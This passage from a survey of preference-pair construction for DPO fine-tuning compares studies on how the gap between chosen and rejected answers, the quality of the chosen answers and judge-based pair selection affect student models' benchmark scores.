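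| Rejected answer | Chosen: highest score | Chosen: $\mu + 2\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | 42.0 | 39.4 |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1 | 50.7 |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| $\mu$ | 48.2 | 46.8 |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3 | 35.2 |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4 | – |

The chosen answers are the same within each column, yet changing the rejected answer moves the score by more than 20 points in the first column. That is far more than Pan and colleagues found when they varied the rejected answer. Most of the spread comes from lower scores at the two ends, where the rejected answer was nearly as good as the chosen one or was the worst of 400. Rejecting any answer between $\mu - 2\sigma$ and the mean worked about equally well, which resembles the levelling off in the Qwen pairings.

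Better chosen answers brought no clear benefit here. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 400 is about $3\sigma$ above the mean, so pairs in different columns can have similar gaps. With a gap of about $2\sigma$, choosing the highest-scoring answer gave 42.3% and choosing the one at $\mu + 2\sigma$ gave 46.8%. With a gap of about $\sigma$, they gave 28.4% and 35.2%. Results were lower with the better chosen answer in both cases, perhaps because the rejected answers were better too. All the chosen answers were well above the student's average, and Geng and colleagues also found little benefit from improving chosen answers further in that range.

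Xiao and colleagues attribute the failure of extreme pairs to overfitting. Pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one gave the lowest training loss but not the best student. They argue that extreme scores are statistical outliers, and that the loss flattens when the difference between the two scores is large.

The second part of this explanation isn't quite right, because the DPO loss depends on the student's implied rewards, not the reward model's scores. A similar explanation does work. The worst of 400 answers may well repeat itself, stop halfway or be broken in some other obvious way. Like a string of random symbols, it would soon stop affecting training, before the student had learned much about ordinary mistakes.

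Their practical rule has two steps:

1. Take five random samples and reject the one with the lowest score.
2. Choose the highest-scoring answer from all the samples, however many there are.

As the number of samples grows, the chosen answer keeps improving while the rejected one stays about as bad. Results improved steadily up to 200 samples for three of the students, but those for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell slightly between 100 and 200.

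Xiao and colleagues describe the lowest of five samples as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$. The lowest of five samples from a normal distribution is on average only $1.16\sigma$ below the mean. The difference hardly matters in practice, since rejecting an answer at $\mu - \sigma$ did almost as well as rejecting one at $\mu - 2\sigma$.

Using 400 samples instead of 5 raised the win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 45.2% to 49.1% at best, a small gain for 80 times as much sampling. More samples didn't consistently help with mathematics. The student scored 76.9% on GSM8K after training with 5 samples per prompt, between 75.2% and 76.2% with 20 to 100, and 77.3% with 200.

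Even pairs with the smallest gap improved the student, from 23.8% to 28.4%, whereas pairs from two strong Qwen models with a small gap did harm. One difference is that the student had written both answers itself. Another is that a reward model had ranked each pair, so the labels were probably more reliable than labels based on model size.

### Gap size and pair selection in reasoning

Lee and colleagues trained a reasoning student, Nemotron-8B, on pairs whose rejected solutions always came from s1-3B, and varied the model that wrote the chosen solutions. Using a better model for the chosen solutions made little difference to the student's mathematics, although all the training problems were mathematical, but steadily raised its scores on science questions and programming. The student was already strong in mathematics, which may have left less room to improve.

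They also had a large open model, GPT-OSS-120b, rate each solution from 1 to 5 on five qualities. Two of these are step coherence (whether each step follows from the one before) and signal-to-noise (how little of the text is redundant). The table shows the average gap between chosen and rejected solutions for these two qualities. The second column gives the chosen model's own accuracy on TheoremQA, a test of university-level mathematics and science.

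| Chosen model | Accuracy on TheoremQA | Step coherence gap | Signal-to-noise gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 51.4 | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| s1-14B | 58.6 | 1.60 | 0.94 |
| Nemotron-4B | 55.9 | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Nemotron-8B | 55.6 | 2.01 | 1.18 |
| s1-32B | 65.9 | 2.00 | 1.21 |
| Nemotron-49B | 63.2 | 2.08 | 1.34 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the wider gap caused the gains in science and programming. But the same model wrote the rejected solutions throughout, so the chosen solutions improved whenever the gap widened. Pan and colleagues could cite the same results as evidence that the quality of the chosen solutions caused the gains. Comparing Nemotron-8B with s1-32B could separate the two explanations, because their gaps are nearly equal but s1-32B is about 10 points more accurate on TheoremQA. If the quality of the chosen solutions matters independently of the gap, s1-32B's solutions should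 make better training data.

Lee and colleagues also used the ratings to select pairs. From 16,500 pairs of s1-32B and s1-3B solutions, they kept the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 with the widest gap in one quality. The best sets of 1,000 pairs raised accuracy by 2 points on easier mathematics, 2.3 on harder mathematics and 0.8 on science. With 5,000 pairs, accuracy on harder mathematics was within 0.65 points of the 60% reached with the full set.

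Selecting by step coherence gave the best or nearly the best results most consistently. This makes sense because a solution can reach the right answer through steps that don't follow, and the four-way test had suggested that correct final answers weren't the main source of the gains. However, the set of 1,000 pairs selected for step coherence shared 87.1% of its pairs with the set selected for a sensible overall strategy, so any difference between their results has to come from about 130 pairs.

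A bigger problem is the missing comparison with 5,000 random pairs. DPO often gets most of its benefit from the first few thousand examples, so a random third of the data might have done just as well. The harder benchmarks also include two AIME competitions of only 30 problems each, so differences of half a point are meaningless.

Selection doesn't save much work overall, either, because the judge rated every solution five times, for a total of 165,000 ratings across the full set. Training on all 16,500 pairs could well take less work. Selection makes more sense when a developer already has the ratings or when training on extra pairs harms the model.

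### Direct comparisons between pair-building methods

The table lists the closest comparisons, including some from earlier sections. Each row uses a single student and gives the results in the same order as the methods. Figures with a plus or minus sign are changes from the untrained student, and the rest are scores after training.

| Study | Student | Task | Methods compared | Results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
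| Yao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | Knowledge Crosswords | Wrong-over-wrong; right-over-wrong (student's own answers) | 58.4; 80.5 |
| Geng and colleagues | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | 11 benchmarks | Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B; strong models' answers with a judge | 63.4; 63.0 |
| Curci and colleagues | Gemma2-2B-it | 7 benchmarks | Qwen3-4B over 0.6B; many models' answers with a judge | +1.6; +3.8 |
| D'Oosterlinck and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | MixEval-Hard, June version (mean, plain DPO) | Revisions; student's own answers with a judge; fresh stronger answers | −1.7; +0.6; −6.9 |
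| Lahlou and colleagues | Falcon2-11B | GSM8K | Random digits in correct steps; random digits in Gemma's steps | 58.9; 53.7 |
| Di and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7 benchmarks | Ordinary mistakes; plausible generated errors | 44.4; 45.6 |
| Pan and colleagues | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | Better chosen answers; worse chosen answers (similar gap) | 33.0; 24.3 |
| Pan and colleagues | Tülu-3-8B-SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | Wider gap; narrower gap (same chosen answers) | 33.0; 31.6 |
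| Xiao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | Best of 400 over worst of 400; best of 400 over $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 42.0; 49.1 |
| Lee and colleagues | Nemotron-8B | Harder mathematics | All 16,500 pairs; 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps | 60; within 0.65 of 60 |
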